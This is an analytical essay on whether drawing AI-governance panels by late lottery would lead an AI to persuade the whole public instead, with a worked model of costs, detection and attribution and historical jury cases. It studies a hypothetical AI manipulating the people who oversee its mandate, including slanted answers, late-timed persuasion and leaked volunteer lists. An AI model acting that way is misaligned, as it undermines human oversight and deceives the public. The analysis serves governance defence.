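# When deciders are drawn at random and late: does influence move to the whole population?

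## The proposal to draw deciders late, and the objection to it

A mandate for an AI system is a collective decision on what the system may do or whose aims it should serve. It might forbid certain uses, set how much risk a society will accept, or choose the written principles a company trains its models on. Companies now make most of these decisions themselves. Anthropic trains its Claude models on what it calls a constitution, a document that sets out the values they should follow. Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that a small internal team wrote the latest version, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts.

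Several writers want the public to take over part of this work, and many of them would choose the participants by lot (sortition). Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, sketches a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans. It would pick three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures, and a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* goes further and proposes a global system of assemblies that would set binding goals and red lines for AI, which a technical body would turn into standards. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a citizens' assembly to help decide how fast the most advanced systems should develop. *Democratic Preference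 Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) applies sortition without an institution, using a lottery with demographic quotas to pick the people whose judgements train the model.

*What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (2026) assigns such a panel questions of value and acceptable risk, the limits of emergency powers, and the review of how institutions behaved, and leaves the diagnosis of technical failures to specialists. Questions of value have no agreed answer to check against, so if someone sways the panel, its decision will not be visibly wrong.

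### Why an AI might gain from one outcome

Here, saying that an AI prefers an outcome means only that its training has shaped it to act in ways that make the outcome more likely. Such a preference can arise without anyone intending it. Many systems earn reward in training when people approve of what they do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example of why this can favour influencing the people as well as doing the task. An AI system can leave a user, Bob, alone or show him conspiracy theories. Bob dislikes them, so the system loses 100 points of reward the first time it shows him one. But seeing it makes him like them, so the system earns 100 points each time after that. Over any run of more than two rounds, the system earns the most reward by changing what Bob likes.

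*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong and colleagues, 2020) makes the point more generally. If a system pursues its goal while it is still learning from people what the goal is, their feedback becomes a target for optimisation. The paper calls the learning process riggable if the system can push the process towards the goal it prefers, and uninfluenceable if the learned goal depends only on things outside the system's control.

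It is a short step from these two papers to citizens' panels, though neither is about them. A system that earns reward for finishing tasks will usually earn more under a broad permission than under a narrow one, and a panel's verdict is feedback in this sense if it feeds into training. This establishes an incentive, but doesn't show that any existing system acts on it. The preference could also start with the company that operates the system that talks to the public. If its federal contracts depend on the choice of constitution, it has an ordinary commercial reason to want a convenient one.

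### Pool, draw, decision

Under late random selection, a small group called the panel makes the decision. A lottery draws its members so close to the decision that nobody can know who they are or approach them beforehand. They come from the pool, which is everyone who could still be drawn when someone attempts influence. The panel hears the case, decides and disbands, and the faster it does this, the less time anyone has to influence its members.

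In real lotteries, most people cannot be made to serve. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) describes how organisers usually invite a large random sample, then use an algorithm to draw the panel from those who volunteer, under quotas such as 50 women among 100 members and between 20 and 23 people with a college degree. The group that could be drawn therefore shrinks in stages, from the whole population to the invited to the volunteers, and anyone who gets the list of volunteers has far fewer people to influence. De Azevedo and Gölz point out that widely used selection algorithms spread their probability over only a few possible panels. Their algorithm makes the result as unpredictable as the quotas allow, which theorists of sortition regard as an obstacle to bribery.

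Bagg's *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2024), a defence of juries that would check officials' decisions for signs of capture by private interests, gives the fullest account of what the lottery blocks. Nobody can stack a randomly drawn panel with friends, because there is no appointment to influence and no election to fund. Its members also have no careers in office that a powerful firm could help or harm, for example with the prospect of a well-paid job afterwards. Bribes and threats remain possible, but Bagg considers them much easier to police than career pressure, and short service leaves little opportunity for them. Advocates of AI assemblies use the same reasoning. One Project expects assemblies to resist lobbying because they have "no donors to please", and *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which proposes panels drawn by lot to oversee advanced AI, says random selection helps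 shield them from capture.

A draw can be random without being late. Members of Frazier's council would be briefed for three months and then serve for two years, so anyone who wants their votes would have more than two years to try to influence 100 identifiable people. Bagg's juries would sit for days, or a few weeks at most. But their members would have less time to learn, and so would depend more on whoever briefs them.

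### The objection

Influence aimed at particular known deciders, whether by argument, pressure or reward, is targeted influence. Late random selection is meant to make it impossible. The objection is that an AI would then turn to pool-wide persuasion, an attempt to shift the opinions of everyone who might be drawn, so that any panel leans the desired way. Set out in steps:

1. The AI prefers one outcome of the mandate to another.
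2. It cannot know who will sit on the panel.
3. The panel mirrors the pool, so an opinion that spreads in the pool will spread on the panel too.
4. The AI can reach the pool.
5. Therefore shifting the pool is its best remaining route to the outcome it prefers.

In Armstrong's terms, the lottery makes the choice of deciders uninfluenceable, but the opinions they arrive with can still be influenced.

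The work on training incentives supports premise 1. Juries can test premise 2, because courts have long drawn deciders whose names nobody knew in advance. Citizens' assemblies can test premise 3, since volunteers may differ from people who decline, and members can change their minds during deliberation. Quotas give little protection here because they fix how many women or graduates sit on the panel but not what those members believe, so opinion can change in every group while the quotas are still met.

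The figures relevant to premise 4 are already large. According to Landemore, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026 and passed a billion monthly users in June. She puts Google's Gemini above 900 million monthly users and Meta AI at about a billion. She cites these numbers to argue that the companies could ask much of humanity what it wants from AI. But the same channels could also be used to try to persuade those people. Experiments on AI persuasion can help show whether that would work. They also bear on step 5, because if a message to a stranger works nearly as well as one tailored to a known person, an AI loses little influence when it can't know in advance who will decide.

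Step 5 also assumes, though the list leaves this out, that blocking one form of influence will lead to displacement, the move to another form that remains open, and that the effort will go to the pool. *Would sortition help against corruption?* (2016), a blog post on citizen juries that would vote on laws, agrees that a temporary jury is hard to reach in time to bribe, but asks who will supply the information it needs. An AI that helped write the jury's briefing papers might not need to influence the pool.

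Blocked activity does not always move, either. Criminologists have studied for decades whether better locks or lighting merely displace burglars to the next street. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder to commit in a particular setting. They found displacement in 26 percent of 574 observations and a fall in crime beyond the project's own target in 27 percent. Where crime did move, less of it moved, on average, than was prevented. By analogy, late random selection could drive some influence into the pool and still leave less influence overall.

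The analogy is loose, and it probably makes the lottery look better than it should. A burglar who finds a street well lit has to spend more effort and take more risk to find another, and may not bother. An AI that talks to millions of people every day is already talking to many of those who could be drawn. Still, the crime figures are a good reason not to treat step 5 as automatic.

### Reasons and manipulation

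The objection covers honest persuasion as well as manipulation, because the panel leans the same way whichever method moved the pool. Honest persuasion gives people reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation bypasses their judgement by deceiving them, playing on a fear, or hiding who is speaking and why. A billion truthful conversations could tilt a panel if they always dwelt on the benefits of a broad mandate and seldom on its dangers.

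A rule against every attempt to change the public's mind would forbid democratic politics, so any rule has to distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. That is hard to do from outside. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical model can describe influence that looks sinister under one story and welcome under another. Asking people afterwards does not settle the question, because Bob wants conspiracy theories once he has been converted to them.

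### Two rival verdicts

Suppose an AI, or a company behind it, does try to influence the whole pool from which deciders are drawn. People who accept that this would happen still disagree about whether the lottery has made things better, as political theorists earlier disagreed about government by lot.

On the optimistic view, influence becomes harder to exert and easier to see. Someone who could once have bribed a few officials now has to sway a whole population, and each extra person might notice and complain. *Criteria for the application of sortition in a political system* (2017) argues similarly that a larger panel is harder to corrupt and that attempts to manipulate it are reported sooner, though it is discussing panels of 400 to 600 people. Extending the argument to a pool of millions seems fair for bribes and threats, which people recognise. It is much weaker for a slightly slanted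 answer to an ordinary question, because the user sees nothing to report.

The pessimistic verdict starts from that slanted answer. Influence spread over a whole population is thinner, because most people need no push and the rest need only a small one. It looks like the ordinary opinion change that goes on all the time. Nobody can trace it, because unlike a bribe it has no giver, no sum of money and no recipient who can testify.

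Both verdicts could be partly right, because each combines three issues that can vary separately. The first is how much money, time or computing it takes to move the decision by a given amount. The second is detection, which means noticing an attempt at influence or a shift of opinion caused by one. The third is attribution, which means showing who or what caused the attempt or shift. A lottery could increase the resources needed to influence a decision and also make attribution harder.

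Pollsters may be able to detect a shift in opinion without being able to tell what caused it. Suppose a pollster puts the same question to large samples in August and October, and support for strict limits on an AI system falls from 66 to 60 percent. Suppose also that a popular chatbot caused half of the fall. The pollster has detected the shift but can't attribute half of it to the chatbot from these results alone, because other events in those weeks could also have changed people's views.

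In the real autumn of 2026, several other events could have shifted opinion about AI. AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, the head of Anthropic called for a slower pace, and President Trump replied that the United States had to stay ahead of China. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collected five national polls from that year in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls worded their questions differently, so the differences between their results don't measure a change in opinion. Even repeating the same question would show only the combined effect of all these influences. To isolate the chatbot's effect, an investigator would need records of its conversations, or a comparable group of people who had never used it or heard its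 arguments from a friend. If the chatbot had cancelled out a rise in concern that the break-ins would otherwise have caused, the poll would have shown no change and nobody would have started to investigate.

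## A worked example: 101 deciders drawn from ten million people

Whether influence takes more resources or becomes easier to notice under a lottery depends partly on arithmetic, and an invented example shows which numbers matter most. A lottery draws a panel of 101 people from a pool of ten million adults. The panel votes on whether to give an AI system a broad mandate, and a simple majority of 51 decides. The AI prefers the broad mandate. When it starts trying to influence people, 45 percent of the pool supports the mandate and 55 percent opposes it.

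The model is deliberately simple. Every seat is an independent draw from the pool, with no quotas, and nobody declines to serve. Members vote for whatever they believed when the lottery picked them, without deliberating. Nobody campaigns against the AI. Real panels break all of these assumptions, and some of the differences change the results a good deal.

### The chance of winning the vote

If a share p of the pool supports the broad mandate, the number of supporters on the panel follows the binomial distribution, which also describes how many heads come up in a run of coin tosses. The AI wins if supporters hold at least 51 seats:

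Chance of winning = Σ C(101, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 51 to 101

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 101 seats go to supporters. The rest of each term is the probability of any one such arrangement.

At 45 percent support, the sum comes to about 16 percent. So the less popular side wins roughly one draw in six before the AI has done anything. At 50 percent support the chance is even, and at 55 percent it is about 84 percent. A panel of 1,001 members gives much sharper results:

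| Support in the pool | Chance of winning with 101 members | Chance of winning with 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | below 0.1% |
| 48% | 34% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 66% | 90% |
| 55% | 84% | above 99.9% |

The larger panel matches the pool more closely because chance differences average out over more seats. The share of supporters on a panel of n members has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is their share of the pool. With 101 seats that is about 5 percentage points, so a pool with 45 percent support quite often produces a panel with a majority in favour. With 1,001 seats it is about 1.6 points, so a majority would be more than three standard deviations above the expected 45 percent.

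The size of the population hardly matters here. In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) measure how far a random panel's choice falls short of the choice that would suit the whole population best. The panel size needed to keep this shortfall small depends on the number of options and the error one accepts, but not on the size of the population. They cite an earlier result for yes-or-no issues, where the shortfall shrinks with the square root of the panel's size.

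Political theorists usually meet this arithmetic in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if each voter is independently more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right the larger the group, and its reliability approaches certainty. But the mathematics does not require the majority to be right. If "right" is replaced by "in favour of the AI", the same theorem implies that a very large panel will almost always return the view of the pool's majority, however the pool came to hold it.

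Whether a larger panel helps or hurts the AI therefore depends on where opinion stands. Suppose the AI can move the pool by only two points. Going from 45 to 47 percent raises its chance of success from 16 to 27 percent with 101 members, but only from below 0.1 to about 3 percent with 1,001. When the pool is closely divided, the larger panel gives the AI the bigger gain. Going from 49 to 51 percent raises its chance from 42 to 58 percent with 101 members and from 26 to 74 percent with 1,001. Enlarging a panel is a sensible defence against bribery because there are more people to bribe, but it also makes pool-wide persuasion more dependable when opinion is close.

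Even if an AI has given everyone the same arguments, the model can treat the draws as independent because it takes the pool's level of support as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of jury theorems explains that shared evidence correlates votes even if no voter influences another, but the correlation disappears once the calculation takes the common causes as given. Here, everything the AI does before the draw affects the votes through the pool's level of support. Once that level is fixed, knowing one member's vote doesn't help predict the next, apart from a negligible correction because the lottery cannot pick the same person twice.

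Independence fails more seriously after the draw, because members read the same briefing and listen to one another. If a slanted briefing made each member five percentage points more likely to vote for the broad mandate, the AI's chance would rise from 16 to 50 percent. Converting half a million people in the pool would raise it by the same amount, but only 101 people would have to read the briefing.

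Quotas matter much less. De Azevedo and Gölz say the basic version of their lottery is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random and discarding any that miss the quotas. If graduates and non-graduates disagree about AI, fixing the number of graduates removes some of the luck from the draw, so the panel represents the pool slightly better.

### Six converts or half a million

If the AI knew who the 101 members were, it could expect about 45 of them to be on its side already. Converting six others would give it 51 votes.

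If the AI doesn't know the panel members' names, the number of people it has to convert depends on the pool-to-panel ratio, which is the number of people in the pool for each seat on the panel. Ten million divided by 101 is about 99,000. Each convert has roughly one chance in 99,000 of getting a seat, so the AI has to convert about 99,000 people to gain one seat on average. Gaining five seats on average takes about 495,000 conversions, which raises support in the pool from 45 to almost exactly 50 percent.

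Six converts on a known panel settle the vote, provided they stay converted. Converting half a million people in the pool, more than 80,000 times as many, gives the AI only an even chance of winning. It would have to convert a million people for an 84 percent chance, and about 1.6 million for a 99 percent chance.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimate that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74. At that price, persuading 495,000 voters would cost about $24 million to $37 million. Someone who knew who was on the panel could use the same money to offer six members about $4 million to $6 million each. On cost alone, the lottery makes a large difference to anyone who has to pay for access to the public.

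An AI that already talks to the whole pool would pay much less, because most of the published price goes on getting people to talk to a chatbot at all. Running a conversation cost only about five cents. Chen and colleagues assume that each conversation raises support by five percentage points, so one convert takes twenty conversations, or about $1, and 495,000 converts cost about $500,000. But the AI would have to hold a persuasive conversation with practically all ten million people, and its chance of winning would still be only even. If one conversation per person can do no more than this, spending more money will not help. The AI would need repeated conversations or a more persuasive message.

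More persuasive models may already exist. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested four models available in late 2025, which shifted support by 12 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. These shifts were measured straight after the chat, so they are not directly comparable with the five points in the cost estimate. Five points is roughly what remained about a month after a chat in the 2025 study, where the initial effect was about 13 points. If we assume the newer effects fade in the same proportion, between 5 and 7 points would remain.

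However, a persuader may not need the effect to last. Late random selection hides the names of the members, but organisers usually have to announce when an assembly will meet. An AI that knew the date could wait until the final week to persuade people. With an effect of 12 to 19 points, it could convert 495,000 people with 2.6 to 4.2 million conversations.

Opponents would push the cost up again. If a rival campaign won back three of the five points, support would end at 47 percent and the AI's chance at 27 percent. The protection this gives depends on whether the rival can reach the same people. An advertising campaign that pays for every minute of attention is at a disadvantage against a system that those people consult several times a day.

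The figures change most if the AI can find out who has volunteered. Organisers of real assemblies usually draw the final panel from people who have accepted an invitation. Suppose there are 2,000 such volunteers, 45 percent of them support the broad mandate, and their names leak before the final draw. The pool-to-panel ratio falls from 99,000 to about 20, and gaining five seats on average takes only 99 conversions. At the published price, that would cost between $4,800 and $7,300, although reaching particular people may cost more per head than reaching whoever responds to an advertisement. The draw is still just as random, but the persuader's cost depends on how many people could still be drawn when the influence takes place. Organisers who guard only the final list of members therefore lose most of the protection that a large pool could provide.

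### Would anyone notice?

Suppose that someone acting for the AI approaches six members of a known panel, and that each has a 5 percent chance of reporting the approach. Like all the reporting rates that follow, this one is an assumption. The chance that at least one member reports is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. If only half of such approaches succeed, the AI must approach twelve members to win six votes, and the chance of a report rises to 46 percent.

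Now suppose the AI instead tries to persuade people across the pool and converts one in ten of those it reaches. It has to reach five million people to get about half a million converts. If each person it reaches has a one-in-a-million chance of noticing and reporting something, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁵'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. On these figures, pool-wide persuasion is far more likely to be discovered than six private approaches, as the optimistic view of the lottery predicts.

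But the result depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-million rate. At one in ten million, the chance of a report falls to 39 percent, and at one in a hundred million to 5 percent. The two strategies carry the same risk of a report when the rate is about one in 16 million. One in a million is probably much too low for an openly partisan message, but the true rate could be close to zero for an answer that only gives the benefits of a broad mandate more space than its dangers.

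Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, studied a related problem, using three exposed scandals to estimate how often people who share a secret give it away. The estimates ranged from about 4 in a million per insider per year, for mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, to about 2.5 in 10,000, for unreliable forensic work at the FBI. One in a million is lower than any of these rates, but they may not carry over, because Grimes's insiders, unlike someone reading a slanted answer, were in a position to know that there was a secret.

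The closer parallel is with any employees who set up or approved the persuasion. Grimes's formula, with his highest rate, gives fifty such employees only about a 1 percent chance of exposing it within a year. If the behaviour had emerged in training without anyone intending it, there might be no insiders to expose it.

A report also has to stand out from other complaints. Five million people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of reporting, produce five correct reports on average. If we also assume that one in 10,000 of them complains for an unrelated reason that the chatbot is biased, the five correct reports arrive among 500 others. Each of the five also rests on a single conversation, which may look reasonable on its own.

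Detection is even harder if the list of volunteers leaks. If the AI talks to all 2,000 of them while they use it as usual, and each has the same one-in-a-million chance of reporting it, the chance of any report is 0.2 percent. The AI then has only a small group to influence and can do so through ordinary conversations, which attract little notice.

Surveys can reveal a shift that no individual has noticed, if they are large enough. Suppose pollsters question a fresh random sample before the persuasion and another one after it. The number of people they need in each wave is approximately:

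n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the levels of support in the two waves, and d is the difference between them. The 7.85 comes from two conventional choices, a 5 percent risk of announcing a shift when there was none and an 80 percent chance (the survey's power) of finding a shift that did happen.

Pollsters need about 1,600 people in each wave to detect a rise from 45 to 50 percent, and about 39,000 to detect a rise from 45 to 46 percent, because the sample has to grow with the square of the precision. With 1,000 people per wave, a pollster has an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift only if it is about six points or more. Such a poll would miss many successful campaigns, since a five-point shift is enough to raise the AI's chance from 16 to 50 percent.

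A one-point rise makes little difference with a panel of 101, where going from 45 to 46 percent raises the AI's chance from 16 to 21 percent. It can make a large difference with 1,001 members and an evenly divided pool, where going from 49.5 to 50.5 percent raises the AI's chance from 38 to 62 percent. Pollsters would need about 39,000 interviews before that rise and another 39,000 after it to have a good chance of detecting it.

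### What caused the shift?

Suppose the surveys are large enough and show support rising from 45 to 50 percent. To tell how much of that rise came from the AI rather than other events, investigators need a comparison group of similar people who were not exposed to the AI.

Suppose support rose from 45 to 50 percent among people who used the chatbot and from 45 to 47 percent among comparable people who did not. Two points of the rise are then due to events that affected everyone, and the other three to the chatbot. This subtraction works only if support in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot. It also takes more interviews, because each of the four survey results adds its own sampling error. Investigators need about 8,700 people per group in each wave to detect a three-point effect with 80 percent power.

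In an experiment, researchers can create the comparison group themselves. Chen, Kalla and Le randomly assigned people to a conversation with a chatbot or a placebo, such as an unrelated video, and measured persuasion as the difference between the two groups. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how discussing an issue with a chatbot changes people's views, the control group also talked to a chatbot, but about travel. Six of the study's twelve topics concerned interaction between people and chatbots, and the researchers thought that talking to a chatbot could by itself change opinions on those topics.

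The same precaution would matter for a vote on an AI mandate. Someone who finds a chatbot helpful with tax forms may come to favour giving it more freedom without hearing an argument for that. Investigators who compared users with non-users would count this as persuasion. To separate the two, they would have to compare users who discussed the mandate with users who talked only about other things, but people who bring up the mandate are probably more interested in politics to begin with.

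Outside an experiment, then, a good comparison group is hard to find, and if the AI talks to the whole pool there may be none. The few people who avoid it will be unusual, and they will still hear its arguments from friends and colleagues. In that case, the AI might have contributed none of the five points, all of them, or eight, with other events cancelling three. More interviews would measure the total more precisely but would not show how much of it came from the AI.

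A company could create a comparison group in advance, for example by having its system decline to discuss the mandate with a randomly chosen tenth of users in the months before a vote. This would be cheap, though those users would still hear some of the arguments from friends and colleagues. But it would have to begin before anyone had grounds for suspicion, and it would rely on the company whose product was under investigation. Outsiders could instead put the same questions to the system thousands of times and look for a slant in its answers. They would learn what it tells people, but not how many people changed their minds as a result.

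### What the draw puts out of reach

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* gives definitions that let us say exactly what the lottery achieves. A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the goal it will end up with, averaged over everything that might happen, and unriggable otherwise. A process is uninfluenceable if the agent can discover the goal but not alter it. Every uninfluenceable process is therefore unriggable, but some unriggable processes are still influenceable.

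In the paper's running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and follows the advice. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, at 10 points compared with 1 for a doctor. If the parents are certain to agree, it makes no difference whom the child asks, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable.

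Now suppose each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss. Asking either one gives the same result on average, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask decides the career.

An AI that knows the panel is like the child who knows what each parent will say, since it can pick out the members who will respond to pressure. A late draw prevents this. W(s) is the chance of winning, given by the binomial formula, when a share s of the pool supports the broad mandate. Before the draw, W depends only on the number of supporters, so it makes no difference which 495,000 people the AI converts.

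Suppose the AI could only rearrange opinions, winning over one person for every supporter it lost. The share s would stay at 45 percent and the expected verdict would not change, so the process would be unriggable. It would still be influenceable, since a particular swap could decide the vote if the lottery picked one of the two people.

But persuasion can also change the number of supporters. If the AI does nothing, its chance of winning is W(0.45), or 16 percent. If it converts half a million people, its chance is W(0.50), or 50 percent. The expected verdict depends on what the AI does, so the process is riggable by the paper's definition, even though the draw is fair. For the process to be uninfluenceable, the pool's opinions would also have to be beyond the AI's control.

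In the general remedy the paper describes, the agent pursues the goal people would have given it if nobody had switched it on. For a panel, this would mean adopting the verdict the pool would have produced without the AI's influence. Nobody can observe that verdict, and estimating it requires the same unexposed comparison group that attribution does.

Organisers could instead use opinions recorded before the system's launch. But Carroll and colleagues show that a system trained to satisfy people's initial preferences may have an incentive to keep those preferences in place, even when people would otherwise have questioned them. A mandate based on old opinions would also leave out whatever the public had since learned about the system, including its faults.

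## Juries drawn by lot: ancient Athens and Marshall, Texas

The worked example assumed that a persuader who cannot identify the panel will try to influence the whole pool instead. Courts are a good place to test this assumption because they have drawn deciders by lot, on and off, since antiquity. The parties often have a fortune or a life at stake, which gives them a strong reason to look for other ways to influence the verdict.

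### How Athens drew its juries

The fullest description of an Athenian draw is in the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a treatise from the 320s BC attributed to Aristotle. By then, people had been bribing Athenian juries for about eighty years. According to an earlier chapter, the bribery began after Pericles introduced pay for jurors, and the first man to do it was Anytus, who bribed his way to an acquittal when he was on trial over the loss of the fortress of Pylos.

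Athenians had met similar trouble elsewhere in their government and often responded with a lottery or a larger pool. Local districts used to sell the offices they filled by lot, so the city moved most of those draws to the much larger tribes. The Council used to judge plans for public buildings, but people thought it showed favouritism, so a jury drawn by lot took over.

On a day when the courts sat, the draw went like this:

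1. Every citizen over thirty could serve unless he owed money to the state or had lost his civil rights. Each juror had a boxwood ticket with his name, his father's name, his district and one of ten letters, which split each of the ten tribes into ten roughly equal sections.
2. At his tribe's entrance he dropped the ticket into the chest marked with his letter. An attendant shook the chests, and one of the city's magistrates, the archon, drew a ticket from each. The man whose ticket came out hung up the others from his chest. He got this task by lot because a permanent helper might have tampered with the results.
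3. The archon then drew black and white dice, and each die settled the fate of five tickets. White meant that the five men would serve, and black sent them home.
4. Each man who was to serve drew a counter with the letter of a court. The archon threw his ticket into that court's chest, and an attendant gave him a staff in the court's colour, so that he could not slip into a different one.
5. Once the courts were full, two magistrates drew lots to decide who would preside in which court, so nobody knew beforehand which court he would have.
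6. Inside, a further draw picked five jurors to run the water clock and count the votes.

Athens used lots to assign jurors to courts as well as to select them, which made bribery much less efficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4,000 men turned up for four courts of 500. Each man would have one chance in eight of reaching any particular court, so a briber would have to pay eight men for every vote he hoped to gain. He also could not check how they voted, because jurors voted with two bronze balls, one pierced and one solid, and held them so that their fingers hid the difference.

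The juries were also large, with 500 members in most courts and 1,500 for the most important cases. All these precautions must have made bribery more expensive and riskier, since eight men could reveal it instead of one. Whether the precautions made bribery less common is unknown. Aristotle gives the purpose of many of them but does not say how well they worked.

### Canvassing at the draw

People could lobby jurors at the draw itself, because everyone who might serve was standing in one place. In 343 BC the politician Demosthenes prosecuted his rival Aeschines for misconduct on an embassy to Philip of Macedon. He began his speech, *On the False Embassy*, by reminding the jurors that people had been accosting them "just now at the casting of lots". He asked them to give private entreaties less weight than justice and their oath.

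The canvassers had only a few candidates to talk to for each seat, as would someone with a leaked list of volunteers for a modern assembly. Pleading with the candidates cost nothing.

The complaint is probably true, because Demosthenes was speaking to people who had just been there and would have known if he had made it up. But he was a prosecutor trying to discredit the other side, and he doesn't say how many people were canvassing, who had sent them or whether they changed any votes. The passage also doesn't show that the lottery led people to canvass this way, because Athenians may have pestered jurors just as much before the city had so elaborate a lottery.

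The canvassing was about as easy to detect and attribute as any could be. Hundreds of jurors saw it, and because public men were familiar figures in the city, some presumably knew whose friends the canvassers were.

### The accusers Socrates could not name

In 399 BC an Athenian jury sentenced the philosopher Socrates to death for corrupting the young and not believing in the city's gods. His jurors were ordinary citizens chosen by an earlier form of the lottery. In the *Apology*, his follower Plato's version of the defence speech, Socrates complains about two sets of accusers.

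Socrates could answer his three accusers, Meletus, Anytus and Lycon, in court. He says he is more afraid of people who had been saying for years that he studied the heavens and the things beneath the earth and made the weaker argument the stronger. They had reached most of the jurors in childhood. He cannot call any of them for questioning, and he says that defending himself is like fighting shadows. The only one he can name is a writer of comedies, Aristophanes, whose *Clouds* of 423 BC put a Socrates on stage who claimed to be walking on air.

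This is an early and clear statement of the attribution problem. Socrates can describe the prejudice against him but cannot trace it, partly because people who had believed the stories passed them on in good faith. Besides the comedy, he cites envy, his own habit of showing respected men that they knew less than they thought, and the young men who imitated him. No one could have separated the effects of these influences, since the jurors had all grown up with the same talk. Later in the speech he reckons that thirty votes the other way would have acquitted him. Even a slight prejudice might therefore have decided the case, or the jury might have convicted him without it.

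Since he could not expose the source, Socrates tried to test the rumour. He asked the jurors who had heard him talk to tell one another whether he had ever discussed such things. Jurors can check a belief this way without knowing where it came from, but they need first-hand knowledge and enough time. Socrates complained that he had only a short speech to undo many years of rumour.

The *Apology* is weak evidence of displacement. Aristophanes staged his play 24 years before the trial, so he cannot have been trying to influence the jury. The prejudice grew out of comedy and gossip, rather than from anyone turning to the general public because a lottery had blocked another route. The case is better evidence for a different step of the objection, that jurors drawn fairly bring with them whatever the pool already believes. Even that evidence calls for caution, because Plato had reason to blame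 the verdict on prejudice, and historians disagree about how closely he followed what Socrates said.

### Why the law protects a juror but not a town

American federal courts draw names at random, mainly from lists of voters, and summon people who qualify. On the day of the trial the judge, and often the lawyers, question the candidates in a stage called voir dire. The judge dismisses anyone who plainly can't be impartial, and in a civil case each side can usually reject three more without giving a reason. A civil jury must normally be unanimous, so a party has to persuade every juror to win, but a single bribed juror can prevent a verdict.

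Federal law makes it a crime to try to sway a juror's decision with money, threats or a letter about the case. It does not generally stop a company facing trial from advertising on local television, sponsoring a fair or giving money to a school. One reason is free speech. Another is that a ban on anything that might please a future juror would cover much of the ordinary business companies do in towns where courts sit.

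Sometimes only the timing separates a lawful gift from a crime, and the legal line falls almost exactly where the lottery moves someone from the jury pool to the panel. If a company gives a student a scholarship and the student's mother happens to get a jury summons a year later, nobody has done anything wrong. The company commits bribery if it offers the same money once the mother is on the jury, in the hope of winning her vote.

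Lawyers are less free than their clients to speak publicly, because professional rules restrict statements that are likely to prejudice a trial. *Buying the Verdict* (Cohen and Gurun, 2024) quotes legal scholars who think lawyers' advertising to potential jurors may be more prejudicial than nearly any other kind of expression.

### Buying goodwill in Marshall

Marshall is a small town in East Texas whose federal court became a centre of patent litigation in the 2000s. Raymond (2008), in *Taming Texas*, traces this to Judge T. John Ward, who adopted rules that brought patent cases to trial within 12 to 14 months. His patent docket grew from five cases in 2000 to 87 in 2006. Patent holders who sued won nearly 90 percent of the patent trials in the surrounding district between 2001 and mid-2006. Raymond attributes this partly to strong local belief in property rights and to jurors who were receptive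 to simple, nontechnical presentations.

Patent holders had thus found a way to influence juries despite the lottery, by choosing the court and with it the pool from which jurors were drawn.

Companies could also try to make themselves liked in Marshall. TiVo, which made digital video recorders, sued the satellite television company EchoStar there. Techdirt's *TiVo Bought Some Bull In Marshall, Texas (Literally)* (2009) reports that TiVo paid a record $10,000 for a champion steer in the town and named the animal after itself. TiVo then immediately donated the steer back, according to FindLaw, which describes the purchase as marketing. Two weeks later, on 13 April 2006, the jury awarded TiVo $73.9 million. TiVo's lawyers denied that the steer had influenced the verdict.

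It is unclear whether TiVo was addressing potential jurors or a seated jury. Speicher (2006), in *The Clicker*, a technology column published on 6 April, describes a jury of five men and five women already hearing testimony. TiVo bought the steer only about a week before the column appeared, so the jury may or may not have been seated by then. The timing made no legal difference, because TiVo was addressing the whole town.

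There is no evidence that the steer won TiVo the case, and TiVo had little need of it. *IP plaintiffs flocking to small town* (Daily Record and the Kansas City Daily News-Press, 2006) reported that plaintiffs had won all eight verdicts in Marshall, compared with a national average of 67 percent. Buying the steer might even have hurt TiVo. Techdirt quotes a jury consultant who found it insulting to suppose that people were simple enough to be swayed by such a purchase.

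Samsung, the Korean electronics company, was usually a defendant in Marshall. Cohen and Gurun call it the most sued company in the district. By 2009 the town's Stagecoach Days had become Samsung Stagecoach Days. IP CloseUp's *For Samsung charity begins at “home,” Marshall, Texas* (2015) mentions the company's gifts of cash, monitors and recreational facilities to local charities and schools. Samsung also paid for a show at the winter festival and for scholarships open only to students at high schools in and around Marshall.

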